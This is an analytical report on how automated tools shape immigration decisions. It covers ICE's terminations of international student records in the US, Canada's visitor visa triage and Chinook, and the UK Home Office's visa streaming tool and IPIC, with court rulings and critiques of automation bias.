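Police in Texas arrested Patel for reckless driving in November 2018, and the prosecutor dismissed the charge the following February, according to the restraining order in *Patel v. Lyons*. He had told government agencies about the incident at least twice when he applied to keep his status, and they had let him stay. ICE's spreadsheet listed the case as dismissed. He was about to finish a degree in information systems when ICE terminated his record.

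Mansi Reddy Bushireddy came from India in 2022 for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Texas at Arlington. *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a March 2026 ruling by Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes her case. In April 2023 police arrested her for shoplifting, a misdemeanour. Prosecutors dropped the charge that August, after she had completed an awareness course and community service. ICE's spreadsheet listed the outcome as "DISMISSED", but ICE terminated her record on 4 April 2025, while she was doing her practical training. Her university told her the next day, and she had no chance to respond. The State Department revoked her visa soon afterwards.

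The information was incomplete for Manoj Mashatti, a data engineer who had studied in Dallas. Police had arrested him for drunk driving in 2022, and a court dismissed the charge after a period of probation. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), ICE said it did not know the outcome when it made the match, and it terminated his record without finding out.

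None of these charges came close to meeting the legal standard for ending a student's status. Under the federal regulation, a student loses status over a crime only after a conviction for a violent offence that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Bushireddy had no conviction, and the offence she was charged with was not violent and did not carry a possible sentence that long.

The lawsuits probably make the list of 6,400 students look worse than it was, because someone with a serious conviction has less reason to go to court. On the other hand, Sooknanan pointed out that only students who could afford a lawyer were able to sue, and many others with equally weak charges may have gone home. The government has not published how many people on the list had convictions that met the standard.

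### The government's account of termination

Watson told Reyes that a terminated record was a "red flag" that prompted a school to check whether the student was still following the rules. Johnny Walker, the government's lawyer, added that termination did not end anyone's legal status. He told the court that Patel had been in the country lawfully all along. In Bushireddy's case, the government argued that generally only an immigration judge or USCIS could end a student's status.

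This is hard to reconcile with what ICE told the schools. ICE entered "otherwise failing to maintain status" as the reason for Bushireddy and Mashatti. On its website, DHS told students with that kind of termination to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately, and warned that they would lose permission to work. Walker acknowledged that some schools had stopped students from attending classes. At the hearing, Watson could not point to any effort to tell schools that a termination was only meant as a flag, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KION.

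Walker also conceded that the reason entered for Patel was "not necessarily the right one". He stressed that he was only guessing, but his best guess was that staff had picked it from a drop-down menu because no other option had a field for entering the police match. If so, a request for a check became a finding that thousands of students had broken the rules partly because of the form's layout.

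Reyes thought ICE could have raised a red flag more simply by writing to the universities, naming the students and suggesting that the universities look into them. The universities could then have checked enrolment and asked the students about the charge while the students kept studying. Sooknanan later rejected the government's account altogether, asking why ICE would terminate thousands of records if doing so had no effect on anyone's status.

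### Restored records and the injunction of 22 May

Students filed at least 100 lawsuits, and judges across the country issued dozens of temporary orders in their favour. On 25 April 2025, DHS reactivated the records. Its lawyers told the courts that the records would stay active while ICE wrote a policy on terminations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. ICE had also checked whether each police record belonged to the right student, and found 23 false matches. That was all it checked, so Patel's and Bushireddy's records would have stayed terminated, because ICE had identified both students correctly.

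White issued a preliminary injunction on 22 May that protected affected students nationwide. It barred the government from arresting or detaining them over the terminations and from terminating their restored records again while the lawsuits continued. White found that schools treated a terminated record as a loss of status and that students lost their permission to work. Students had missed weeks of study and employment, and restoring their records could not make up for that.

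The government appealed. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept the order's nationwide scope but allowed arrests based on important new information unrelated to the terminations. White amended his order to match in November.

The government also argued that the individual lawsuits were now pointless because the students had their records back. Almost all judges have disagreed. In 2026 Reyes ruled for Patel, Sooknanan for Bushireddy, and Judge Richard Leon for Mashatti. Each found the termination "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency cannot justify by the facts and the law it was supposed to apply. Sooknanan barred ICE from terminating Bushireddy's record again for any reason not found in a statute or regulation.

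The restoration was also incomplete. SEVIS permanently stores each student's earlier termination, and the State Department declined to restore the visas it had revoked. Students whose visas were revoked can stay and study, but they cannot go home and return without a new visa. They must apply for it to the department that revoked the last one, and courts will generally not review a refusal.

### The policy of 26 April

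The day after DHS restored the records, ICE sent its staff a new policy on when they may terminate a student's record. They may do so if they have objective evidence that the student is no longer complying with the terms of their status, or if they have confirmed that the State Department revoked the student's visa with immediate effect. The policy, whose key passages AIP reproduces, also allows the State Department to consider unfavourable information from ICE when deciding whether to revoke a visa.

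The new policy's confirmation rule would have stopped ICE from mistakenly citing a visa revocation as grounds for terminating Patel's record, because he had no valid visa to revoke. But the rule gives less protection to a student with the same dismissed charge and a valid visa. ICE can still send the match to the State Department, which can revoke the visa at its discretion, and ICE can then terminate the record. Staff must confirm the revocation but need not ask whether the charge justified it. Leon noted that the policy does not address whether an arrest or prosecution can lead to termination, and Sooknanan found that it set no new limits on how ICE decides that a student has failed to maintain status.

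The mass terminations had not resumed as of March 2026, according to AIP. But the State Department reported revoking 8,000 student visas in 2025, most of them after encounters with the police. The department has not published enough detail to show whether officials still rely on a simple match with the NCIC.

### Which check would have caught which error

| Error | Example | Check that would have caught it |
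|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | The 23 false matches | A second comparison of identities before termination |
| Outcome ignored | Bushireddy's dismissed charge | Reading the spreadsheet and removing the name |
| Outcome unknown | Mashatti's drunk-driving charge | Asking the student or the Texas court |
| Wrong reason entered | Patel's "failure to maintain status" | Comparing the entry with the file before sending it |
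| Charge outside the regulation | All three students | Comparing the charge with the regulation |

The identity check worked fairly well. If the 23 false matches were the only ones left among the 6,400, more than 99 percent of the names that ICE passed on belonged to the right people. The more important measure of precision is the share of these students who had actually lost the right to stay. That share may have been very low, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it.

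Notifying students first would have caught the widest range of errors, because students know whether a police record is theirs and how the case ended. Reyes said that if ICE had written to Patel first, he or his lawyers would have replied that he was still in status, and there would have been no lawsuit. Bradley Banias, Patel's lawyer, represented about 125 affected students and knew of none who had received a warning. Sending 6,400 letters and waiting a few weeks for replies would have cost far less than defending 100 lawsuits.

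The last row of the table is different because the error came from the policy. ICE treated an appearance in the police database as a failure to maintain status, which the regulation does not allow. As in Öztürk's case, a closer reading of the file would not have been enough. An analyst could have saved Bushireddy's record only by applying the regulation, and would have needed the authority to overrule a division chief who wanted everyone's record terminated. White's injunction addressed both the hasty review and the wrong rule by requiring the government to review each student individually under the criteria in the federal regulations, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Blocked From Revoking Visa Status of Foreign Students* (2025).

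## Canada's automated sorting of visitor visa applications

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses software mainly to find visitors who need less scrutiny. The software triages every visitor visa application from abroad, meaning it sorts them into groups that get more or less human attention, and approves part of the easiest ones without an officer. All other applications go to an officer for a full review, as they did before the department used the software. The department therefore presents the system as a way to process some applications faster without harming anyone. Critics reply that applicants who don't get the faster processing are worse off than those who do.

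### Rules learned from past decisions

The department began automated sorting in 2018 with online applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated its models for those two countries and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister.

Each model combines rules that officers wrote with rules that software learned. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on records released under Canada's access-to-information law, describes how this worked for China. The department's Beijing office wrote the "Officer Rules" from statistics, industry trends and past cases, and the system applies them first. Analysts then gave a machine-learning program past applications and the officers' decisions on them. The program tested millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics,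 and those reliably associated with approval or refusal became the "Model Rules".

The learned rules form a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that leads each application to exactly one endpoint. In a made-up example, the first question is whether the applicant has held a Canadian visa before, the second is whether she has a steady job, and two yeses lead to "routine". IRCC keeps the real questions secret to prevent fraud, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. The department also says that lawyers, policy experts, officers and data analysts review the rules, and that the system does not create or use new ones on its own.

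The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the method in 2018. *Is This Not Enough?* recounts that refusals made up a fairly small share of the training cases, so a model could have scored well by predicting approval for everyone. Under-sampling, or training on only some of the more common cases, can correct for this. The council praised the decision tree as transparent but suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The tree may be less accurate than those models, but staff can trace exactly which facts placed an application in which group.

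The model learns from officers' past decisions, so it predicts what an officer would decide, not whether the visitor would go home on time. It can therefore reproduce officers' biases. A parliamentary committee found in 2022 that racial bias contributed to low study permit approval rates for French-speaking Africans, which had fallen to 27 percent, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Study permits are a separate program, and no comparable independent review has examined whether the newer triage system produces uneven results.

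### Three tiers

A visitor visa applicant must be both eligible and admissible. Eligibility mainly means convincing the immigration department that the applicant will leave when their stay ends. Admissibility means that no criminal or security problem bars them. The triage system assesses only eligibility. *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis based partly on internal government records, describes three tiers in the system.

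| Tier | Applications in it | Who assesses eligibility | Who checks admissibility and makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine ones, of a kind with a 99% approval rate | Software, except for a 10% sample that officers review | Officer |
| 2 | Those that fit neither Tier 1 nor Tier 3 | Officer | Officer |
| 3 | Those that resemble applications with a high refusal rate | Officer | Officer |

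If Mariam visited Canada a few years ago, she may well be in Tier 1. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes an applicant who was approved to visit in the past ten years as an example of a non-complex case. The software would then approve her eligibility, and an officer would check her admissibility and decide whether to issue the visa. The officer could overturn the software's finding if something in the file cast doubt on it. If this is her first trip, an officer will probably assess both her eligibility and her admissibility.

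For the China model, the department based Tier 3 on a refusal rate of 40 percent. If that was the tier's average, officers had approved most such applications, and anyone who took "Tier 3" to mean "refuse" would usually be wrong.

The 10 percent sample tests whether the software approves people whom officers would have refused. It cannot find the opposite error, a routine application that the software sends to Tier 2 or 3. An officer can still approve that application, but only after the longer review. The department could look for these errors by comparing the approval rates of different nationalities within each tier. If officers approved nearly all the Tier 3 applicants from one country, the rules would probably be too strict for that country.

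### The claim that the system never refuses anyone

According to the minister's briefing note, none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it. This seems to be true of the triage system. The only decision it makes is to approve eligibility, and Tao, a critic who has obtained many internal records, reports no automated refusals.

The usual reply is that sorting affects the result without deciding it. For example, two applicants might have equally weak proof of savings. The software puts one in Tier 1 because she has visited Canada before, so no officer assesses her eligibility. The other goes to an officer, who notices the weak proof and refuses him. The software did not refuse him, but he had to pass a check that she did not. Whether this is fair depends on how well an earlier visit predicts that someone will go home. Outsiders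 cannot judge that while the rules and their results are secret.

Triage also changes the mix of applications officers review. Suppose officers used to refuse 100 of every 1,000 applications. If software approves the eligibility of the easiest 500, nearly all of those 100 weak cases will be among the 500 left for officers. Their refusal rate will rise from 10 to about 20 percent, although the applicants are the same. Officers may come to expect problems in the files they open, even if nobody tells them how the software sorted those files.

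The effect on delay is less clear. The department told the parliamentary committee that the system made eligibility assessments of non-complex files 87 percent faster, but every applicant still has to wait for a separate admissibility check. In 2023 Canada's auditor general compared processing times in another program, for spouses already living in Canada. Tao reads the results as showing only a minor difference between automated and manual eligibility assessments. Visitor visas may be different, but the comparison suggests that manual assessment does not always mean a much longer wait.

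The quality of the review that the other applicants get is a more serious concern. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. If that is right, officers hardly have time to read each applicant's bank statements, employment letter and travel history, and the department's assurance that a human makes every refusal is much less meaningful than it sounds.

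Since 2023, the department has also used its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which applies machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers confirmed fraud or other misuse. Staff use these patterns to choose new applications for extra verification. The tool does not refuse applications. According to IRCC, it also does not put "red flags" on files or send its results directly to the officers who decide them.

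### What officers know about the sorting

Hiding the triage rules and the system's analysis from officers should reduce automation bias, because an officer who doesn't know that the software put Mariam in Tier 3 cannot defer to that rating.

However, Tao points out that an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the file is in Tier 2 or 3. The 10 percent sample makes this inference only slightly less certain. If the software puts 500 of 1,000 applications in Tier 1 and sends 50 of those to officers as a check, officers assess eligibility for 550 applications. An officer who assumes that each of these is in Tier 2 or 3 will be right 91 percent of the time. A larger sample would hide the result better but save less time. The officer would still not know whether a file was in Tier 2 or Tier 3, which is probably the more prejudicial information. The department also teaches officers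 that the lack of an automatic approval does not mean they should refuse the application.

Hiding the result makes it harder to contest. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer interviewed by New Canadian Media, says applicants cannot formally challenge how the software classified them. The records they can obtain contain no simple note showing whether automated triage was involved. If the software misread Mariam's travel history, she cannot correct the mistake because she will never learn of it.

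A defender of the system could argue that she has nothing to contest, since a result the officer never saw cannot have influenced the refusal. This would be a good argument if officers were unaware of the result, but they partly know it. The argument also doesn't cover the extra scrutiny and any delay.

The department could hide the tier from the officer and disclose it to the applicant after the decision. This would preserve most of the protection against automation bias. The main risk is that consultants who file thousands of applications could compare the results, work out the rules and coach clients to look routine. To avoid this, the department could show the tiers only to a court or an independent auditor.

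### Chinook is a different tool

The triage system is separate from Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that the department launched in 2018, though many applicants and journalists confuse the two. Triage determines what kind of review a file gets before an officer opens it. Officers use Chinook during the review. It copies information from many applications into a spreadsheet so officers can view them together, complete administrative steps in batches and produce refusal notes from standard text.

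The department says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions, but Tao writes that one module uses AI to generate notes about each case. The public evidence does not settle this, but most of what Chinook does would not need AI.

What Chinook shows the officer probably matters more than whether it contains AI. According to an affidavit that Meurrens Law summarises, officers can set up "risk indicators" and "local word flags" to identify applications of possible concern. A match on such a word is an automated flag, even if a person chose the word and the software is a spreadsheet. The department hides the triage result from officers but gives them Chinook, which can display warnings. Tao reports that staff at the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees federal administration, told the department that the risk flags might count as automated decision-making. Ziaie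 Moayyed has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases, so officers either rarely use the indicators or rarely record them.

A different risk is that refusal notes give applicants reasons that could apply to almost anyone. When officers open Chinook, a message warns them that the tool does not replace reviewing documents and that they should write an individual note if the standard text does not match their reasons. This is sensible advice, but an officer with two minutes has a strong incentive to accept the standard text.

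The department deletes Chinook's spreadsheets daily and does not add them to the official case record. If an officer relied on a warning or a misleading summary, a lawyer who requests the file months later may find no sign of it.

### What applicants make of the system

*Is This Not Enough?*, the 2026 study by four University of Toronto researchers, compared the department's account of triage with applicants' own discussions. For the official side, the researchers sorted the contents of the impact assessment and the National Research Council's review by whether they concerned bureaucratic procedure, human discretion or the algorithm. In September 2025, they also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers read and coded the posts in the three topics specifically about visitor visas.

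The study describes three gaps, which it calls asymmetries. One concerns knowledge. The official documents praise the model as easy to interpret, but applicants can't see it, so they try to guess the criteria from one another's refusals. The study's title comes from a post about a friend who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and the writer asked whether that was not enough.

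The documents describe one uniform procedure, but applicants ask whether their passport, a US visa or the office that handles their file makes a difference. Their suspicion is partly correct. The department has separate models for China and India, so an applicant from Beijing goes through different rules from one in Nairobi. This doesn't show that either model is unfair.

The last gap concerns time. The assessment rates the system's effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but people on Reddit describe how a refusal or a long wait affects their plans. One pregnant woman, whose parents had already been refused once, wanted them with her for the birth in November and feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Even if the government reversed a second refusal in December, her parents would have missed the birth.

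The study is better evidence of what applicants don't understand than of how triage affects them. The three topics made up about 5 percent of the posts, or roughly 160. People who post on Reddit are more likely to have had trouble with their applications, and none of them could know which tier they were in. Officers may have caused many of the refusals and delays without any influence from the software. But this uncertainty supports the study's main point, because applicants can't tell whether the software influenced their refusal or delay.

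### What the Directive requires

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, governs how federal departments use automated decision systems. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's risks and safeguards, and publish the results. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels.

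The department rated visitor visa triage as Level 2, the level for systems with moderate and reversible effects. According to *Is This Not Enough?*, this level requires peer review, records of consultation, quarterly reviews, basic bias testing, a way for humans to override the system, and a way for applicants to seek recourse. The quarterly reviews are not the same as quarterly public reports. The assessment repeatedly mentions documents that the public cannot see, such as those on bias testing.

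The duties on explanation and human involvement are limited. Tao, citing the legal scholar Teresa Scassa, reports that systems on the two lower levels need only a plain-language notice that the department uses automation. Departments must release details of a system and its audits only on the two higher levels, where applicants also have a right to a human decision-maker. On Level 2, a human must be able to override the software but need not make each decision. So officers make every visitor visa refusal because the department designed the system that way; the immigration statute would allow automated decisions. However, a system that refused people would probably score higher on the questionnaire and trigger the stricter duties.

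The impact rating depends heavily on how the department answers the questionnaire. By mid-2025 the department had published 11 of the 26 federal assessments and had rated none of its systems above medium impact. For visitor visas, it reasoned that a refusal might affect someone's travel plans or attendance at a meeting. Tao objects that this leaves out people who want to see their families and people who need a visa to reach Canada and claim asylum. Calling the effects of a refusal "moderate and reversible" is harder to defend for those applicants.

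According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, a tool needs no assessment if it neither makes nor recommends a decision about an applicant. The department has assessed visitor visa triage because that system also approves eligibility. It lists an assessment as "not required" for a separate tool that only assigns study permit applications to officers, and as "in progress" for a spreadsheet that consolidates application information, evidently Chinook.

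The peer review released with IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) dates from 2018, before the Directive existed and about four years before the department extended triage to every country. The assessment acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the Directive.

### The Federal Court and *Haghshenas*

A refused applicant abroad can ask Canada's Federal Court to review the decision. In the United States, the doctrine of consular nonreviewability normally prevents such a review. The Federal Court decides whether the officer followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable decision, not whether the applicant deserves a visa. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a reasonable decision requires reasons that are transparent, intelligible and justified by the evidence.

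In *Haghshenas* (2023), Justice Henry Brown considered how AI affects this test. Majid Haghshenas, a 33-year-old Iranian, had applied for a work permit as an entrepreneur. An officer at the visa office in Ankara found his business plan deficient and was not satisfied that he would leave Canada when the permit expired. Haghshenas argued that the refusal was unfair and unreasonable, partly because it was based on AI, namely Chinook.

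Brown rejected that argument. The evidence showed that an officer had made the decision, although Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input. The court had to examine the record and the decision and determine whether the decision was reasonable. If it was, the use of AI could not make it unreasonable. Brown wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

The facts made this a poor test case. The department denies that Chinook is AI, Brown did not define the term, and Tao says it is uncertain whether the officer used Chinook at all. Tao also argues that process and substance are hard to separate. For example, if an officer reads a spreadsheet that leaves out a letter from an applicant's employer, then refuses her for weak ties to her home country, the tool has changed the outcome. A court following Brown's approach can still catch this error if the officer's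 reasons show that nobody considered the letter. The approach works badly when the reasons are standard text, especially because Canadian courts presume that an officer has considered all the material in the file.

Later judges have mostly followed Brown, often in cases where the same lawyer made nearly identical arguments. In *Jamali* (2023), Justice Little dismissed claims about Chinook's lack of human input as speculative. In *Luk* (2024), Justice Aylen held that using algorithms or AI to process an application is not in itself unfair. In *Mehrara* (2024), which concerned refused study permit and visa applications, the court considered how much applicants are entitled to know about the use of such tools. The answer was "not much at all", according to *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters.

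Under these rulings, applicants lose because they cannot prove what the software did, but the department holds the evidence and deletes some of it every day. The judges are right that an accusation without evidence should not overturn a decision. Judges could still ask the department to keep the evidence, since storing a spreadsheet costs little. As of August 2025, Tao had found no published Canadian judgment that mentioned automation bias. The cases have also focused on Chinook, so they reveal little about whether the triage system itself is fair.

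An applicant is more likely to succeed by challenging the officer's reasons. Cassandra Fultz, who represents immigration applicants, told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals whose only stated reason is that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay". Under *Vavilov*, a court can reject reasons that don't account for the applicant's evidence, whether a person or a program wrote them. If Mariam received such a refusal, she could point to her job, her lease and her return ticket without proving anything about software. But she would have to pay for a court case, which may cost more than the trip.

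Since July 2025, the department has been attaching officers' decision notes to some refusal letters in a pilot project. These applicants can read the notes without making a slow request for their records, and may learn which evidence the officer discounted. But the notes do not include a time stamp or any indication of whether the officer used Chinook. With time stamps, a lawyer who represented many refused applicants could check whether an officer had decided their cases only seconds apart.

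## The United Kingdom's visa and enforcement sorting tools

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used software from 2015 to 2020 to rate visa applications by risk, partly on the basis of nationality, and dropped it after a legal challenge. Its immigration enforcement staff use a different tool, which recommends cases for them to act on. With either tool, an official makes the decision, but the tool can influence how closely the official looks at a case and how easy it is to disagree with the rating or recommendation.

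### Nationality in the colour ratings

The British visa streaming tool rated each application green, amber or red, from lowest to highest risk, and passed it to an officer for a decision. It approved nothing itself, unlike Canada's triage, which automatically approves part of the easiest applications.

The tool gave applicants of "suspect" nationalities a higher risk score, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*. The two barristers represented the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), the charity that challenged the tool. They say officials examined applications with higher risk scores more intensively and sceptically, took longer over them and were much more likely to refuse them. This is one side's account, but Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office admitted having a list of countries more likely to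 be deemed a risk and would not name them.

The British visa tool raised an applicant's score if they held a passport from a listed country, regardless of their job or savings. Other facts may have lowered the score, but outsiders could not tell how much weight each one carried. The public accounts do not show that the tool used machine learning, and a list of countries and a scoring formula would have been enough to produce the scores.

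Using nationality was not automatically unlawful. The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, but it lets ministers authorise officials to distinguish between nationalities in immigration matters. There is also a practical argument for it. The Home Office handled about 2.9 million applications in 2015/16, according to *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), who inspects the Home Office's immigration work. If visitors from one country break their visa conditions more often, officers will find more problems by spending more time on that country's applications. This argument depends on how the Home Office identifies those countries.

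### How refusals keep a country on the list

JCWI argued that the tool created a "feedback loop", in which biased enforcement and visa statistics kept the same countries on the list, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. In an invented example of such a loop, countries A and B each send 1,000 applicants, and 100 from each do not qualify for a visa. Country A is on the list, so the tool rates its applicants red and those from B green.

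| Invented example: 1,000 applicants from each country | Country A (red) | Country B (green) |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified applicants refused | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Qualified applicants refused | 45 of 900 | 5 of 900 |
| Total refusals | 125 | 25 |
| Refusal rate | 12.5% | 2.5% |

Officers refuse five times as many people from A as from B, although the two groups are identical. If the Home Office uses refusal rates to update its list, the list will continue to include A but not B.

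Even if the officers handling red files never refused a qualified applicant, country A's refusal rate would still be 8 percent, more than three times country B's, because they would still look harder for problems in A's applications. The Home Office could break the feedback loop by giving a random sample of applications from every country the same close review, without showing officers the colour ratings, and comparing the results. It could also check how many visitors from each country overstayed, although this would not show how many of the people it refused would have overstayed.

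The example shows that the loop is possible but doesn't show how strong it was. Measuring its strength would require the list, the scoring formula and the refusal rates by nationality within each colour.

### What inspectors saw

ICIBI looked at the tool in a report that the Home Office received in 2019 and published in 2020. EIN, an immigration law information service, quotes its main findings. After interviewing and observing officers and examining grant rates, inspectors were confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. Officers assessed them individually, tested the evidence where necessary and were comfortable recommending a visa.

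The inspectors found it "less clear" that officers were judging every green application on its merits, for three reasons. Officers granted nearly all of them, and staff in Croydon gave the rate as 99.5 percent. Officers also had a "daily expectation" of how many cases to complete, and there was little capacity to check the quality of their work.

A grant rate of 99.5 percent could result from careful review or from rubber-stamping. If the tool picked out easy cases well, careful officers would grant almost all of them. An officer who approved 1,000 green applications unread would make a different decision from careful officers in only about five cases, and would finish much sooner. With so little quality checking, managers would probably not notice.

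This makes the finding about red applications less reassuring. As with Canada's triage, applicants who get a close review are at a disadvantage if others with equally weak documents avoid one. An inspector who checks only whether refusals of red applications were justified will miss this disadvantage.

There was little other evidence on the quality of decisions. The Home Office had been moving visa decisions from posts abroad to a few large centres, and critics worried that officers would lose local knowledge. ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, the report EIN quotes, found little evidence for that concern. But it also found that the Home Office could not refute the concern, because it had not tried to compare decision quality before and after the moves.

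David Bolt, the chief inspector at the time, urged the Home Office to "demystify" the tool, though he accepted that the department was right to be wary of giving useful information to "unscrupulous parties". His recommendation did not require publishing the formula. The Home Office could have explained what the colours meant for an officer's work and released the grant rates without telling anyone how to get a green rating.

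### The withdrawal in 2020

JCWI brought its case with Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and the law. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that JCWI argued the tool discriminated unlawfully under the Equality Act and was irrational, a ground on which British courts can strike down official decisions. JCWI wanted the court to declare the tool unlawful and stop the Home Office from using it until after a thorough review.

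On 3 August 2020, government lawyers replied that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign of the process", and it did so on 7 August. The redesign would consider "unconscious bias and the use of nationality", according to SCL's *Home Office to change visa streaming algorithm*. In a more guarded public statement, quoted in Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020), the Home Office said it had been reviewing the tool and wanted to make its processes "even more streamlined and secure".

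JCWI called the case the first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system in the UK. The challenge stopped the tool, but no judge ruled on it, so there is no judgment on whether a feedback loop makes the use of nationality irrational, or on how far ministers can go in authorising such use. The Home Office also avoided a ruling that would have bound it when it designed the replacement.

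The redesign was due by 30 October 2020, but more than two years later inspectors found the Home Office still using what it called an "interim workflow routing solution". EIN reports that the Home Office's visit visa staff processed over 1.29 million applications from January to September 2022. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* concluded that the new system "would appear to be compliant with equality laws". The inspector's endorsement is cautious, and a court might test compliance more strictly.

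### IPIC and the next enforcement case

The Home Office's other tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), helps immigration enforcement staff choose what to work on. The official account of it comes largely from a freedom of information dispute. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and access to official information, decided the dispute in its *Decision notice* (2024).

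IPIC uses written "business rules". Each rule includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions, and recommends which immigration action staff should consider next. A hypothetical rule might select people whose last application failed, who have no appeal pending and who hold a valid passport. The rule first searches the widest possible pool of records. Managers can then narrow the results to suit their priorities, and staff see the results in ranked order. Staff accept a recommendation if the action is appropriate and reject it if not. The Home Office says the tool "is not trained", meaning it does not learn its rules from past cases.

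The Home Office says IPIC plays no part in applications to enter or stay in the country, or in decisions on removal directions or immigration bail. The requester thought the training material suggested wider use, but the Commissioner disagreed. The Home Office added that immigration casework includes many processes he had not listed. It has therefore ruled out IPIC's use in the decisions he asked about, but has not fully explained which actions IPIC recommends.

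Computer Weekly reports that the campaign group Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO in August 2025, alleging that IPIC and another tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, break data protection law. The Commissioner's 2024 decision was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, so it did not settle that question.

### The cost of saying no

IPIC's user guides reportedly require staff to give a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. This difference can change what a busy officer decides.

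Take an officer who wants to get cases right but is short of time. After reading a file, she puts the chance that the recommendation is wrong at *p*. Avoiding one mistake is worth *L* minutes of work to her, whether the mistake is a bad acceptance or a bad rejection. Rejecting takes *c* minutes longer than accepting, because she has to write an explanation. Rejecting avoids a mistake with probability *p* and causes one with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth the trouble only if (2*p* − 1)*L* is greater than *c*, or:

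*p* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*L*)

If accepting and rejecting a recommendation take the same time, an officer rejects it whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting it requires a five-minute explanation and avoiding a mistake is worth 20 minutes to her, she rejects it only when she is more than 62.5 percent sure it is wrong. On a busy day, she may be willing to spend only 10 minutes to avoid a mistake, which raises the threshold to 75 percent. If she is willing to spend only five, she never rejects a recommendation. Training her about automation bias would not help much, because she is no less careful with the evidence and trusts the software no more than before.

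The difference also adds up over a day. Suppose she reads 60 recommendations for four minutes each, and 18 are wrong. Explaining the 18 rejections adds 90 minutes to her four hours of reading. A colleague who accepts every recommendation finishes 90 minutes earlier, and nothing in his record would prompt questions.

The Home Office replies that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages staff to reject those they think are inappropriate. The lack of targets should help, since a target for acceptances would be worse than an awkward form, but encouragement doesn't save an officer the 90 minutes.

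The other reply is that accepting a recommendation also takes work, because nothing happens to the person until staff enter the action in the main casework system. If this takes as long as explaining a rejection, *c* is zero and the pressure to accept disappears. If it takes longer, the officer has a reason to reject. The pressure also depends on who makes the entry and whether managers count it as a completed task. Officers may see an entry that moves a case forward as progress and a written rejection as lost time.

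Asking reviewers to explain only their rejections teaches the designers nothing about wrongly accepted recommendations, which are the errors that can harm someone. There is still a reasonable argument for the practice. When most recommendations are sound, designers need to learn from the exceptions, and repeated statements of agreement teach them nothing.

A neutral design would require the same explanation whether the officer accepts or rejects a recommendation. Writing a full five-minute explanation for all 60 would take an unrealistic five hours. She could instead spend one minute on each, naming the fact in the file that decided it, and write a full explanation for six selected at random after she has decided. That also takes 90 minutes, but the total is the same whether she rejects none or 18. The design could also require more explanation when she accepts, because an acceptance may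 lead to action against someone.

### What the person decides

The Home Office told the requester that, with IPIC, "the final decision always rests with the caseworker." It added that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. No available evidence suggests this is untrue. Under the streaming tool, too, an officer formally decided each visa application, whatever its colour rating.

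But the assurance covers only the last step. IPIC determines which of many thousands of records an officer sees, and in what order. An officer can reject the case on her screen, but she cannot easily notice that the rules keep selecting people of one nationality, or that they never select someone whose case she would have thought more urgent. Managers who refine the results could see such patterns if they looked for them.

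The Home Office checks the rules once a year by taking a random sample of data from a feature or rule. This might reveal that a rule is selecting people whose appeals are still pending, but it would not show whether officers had read the files before accepting IPIC's recommendations. To check that, the Home Office would also need a second officer to examine some accepted cases without knowing what IPIC recommended.

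### Meaningful involvement under the 2025 Act

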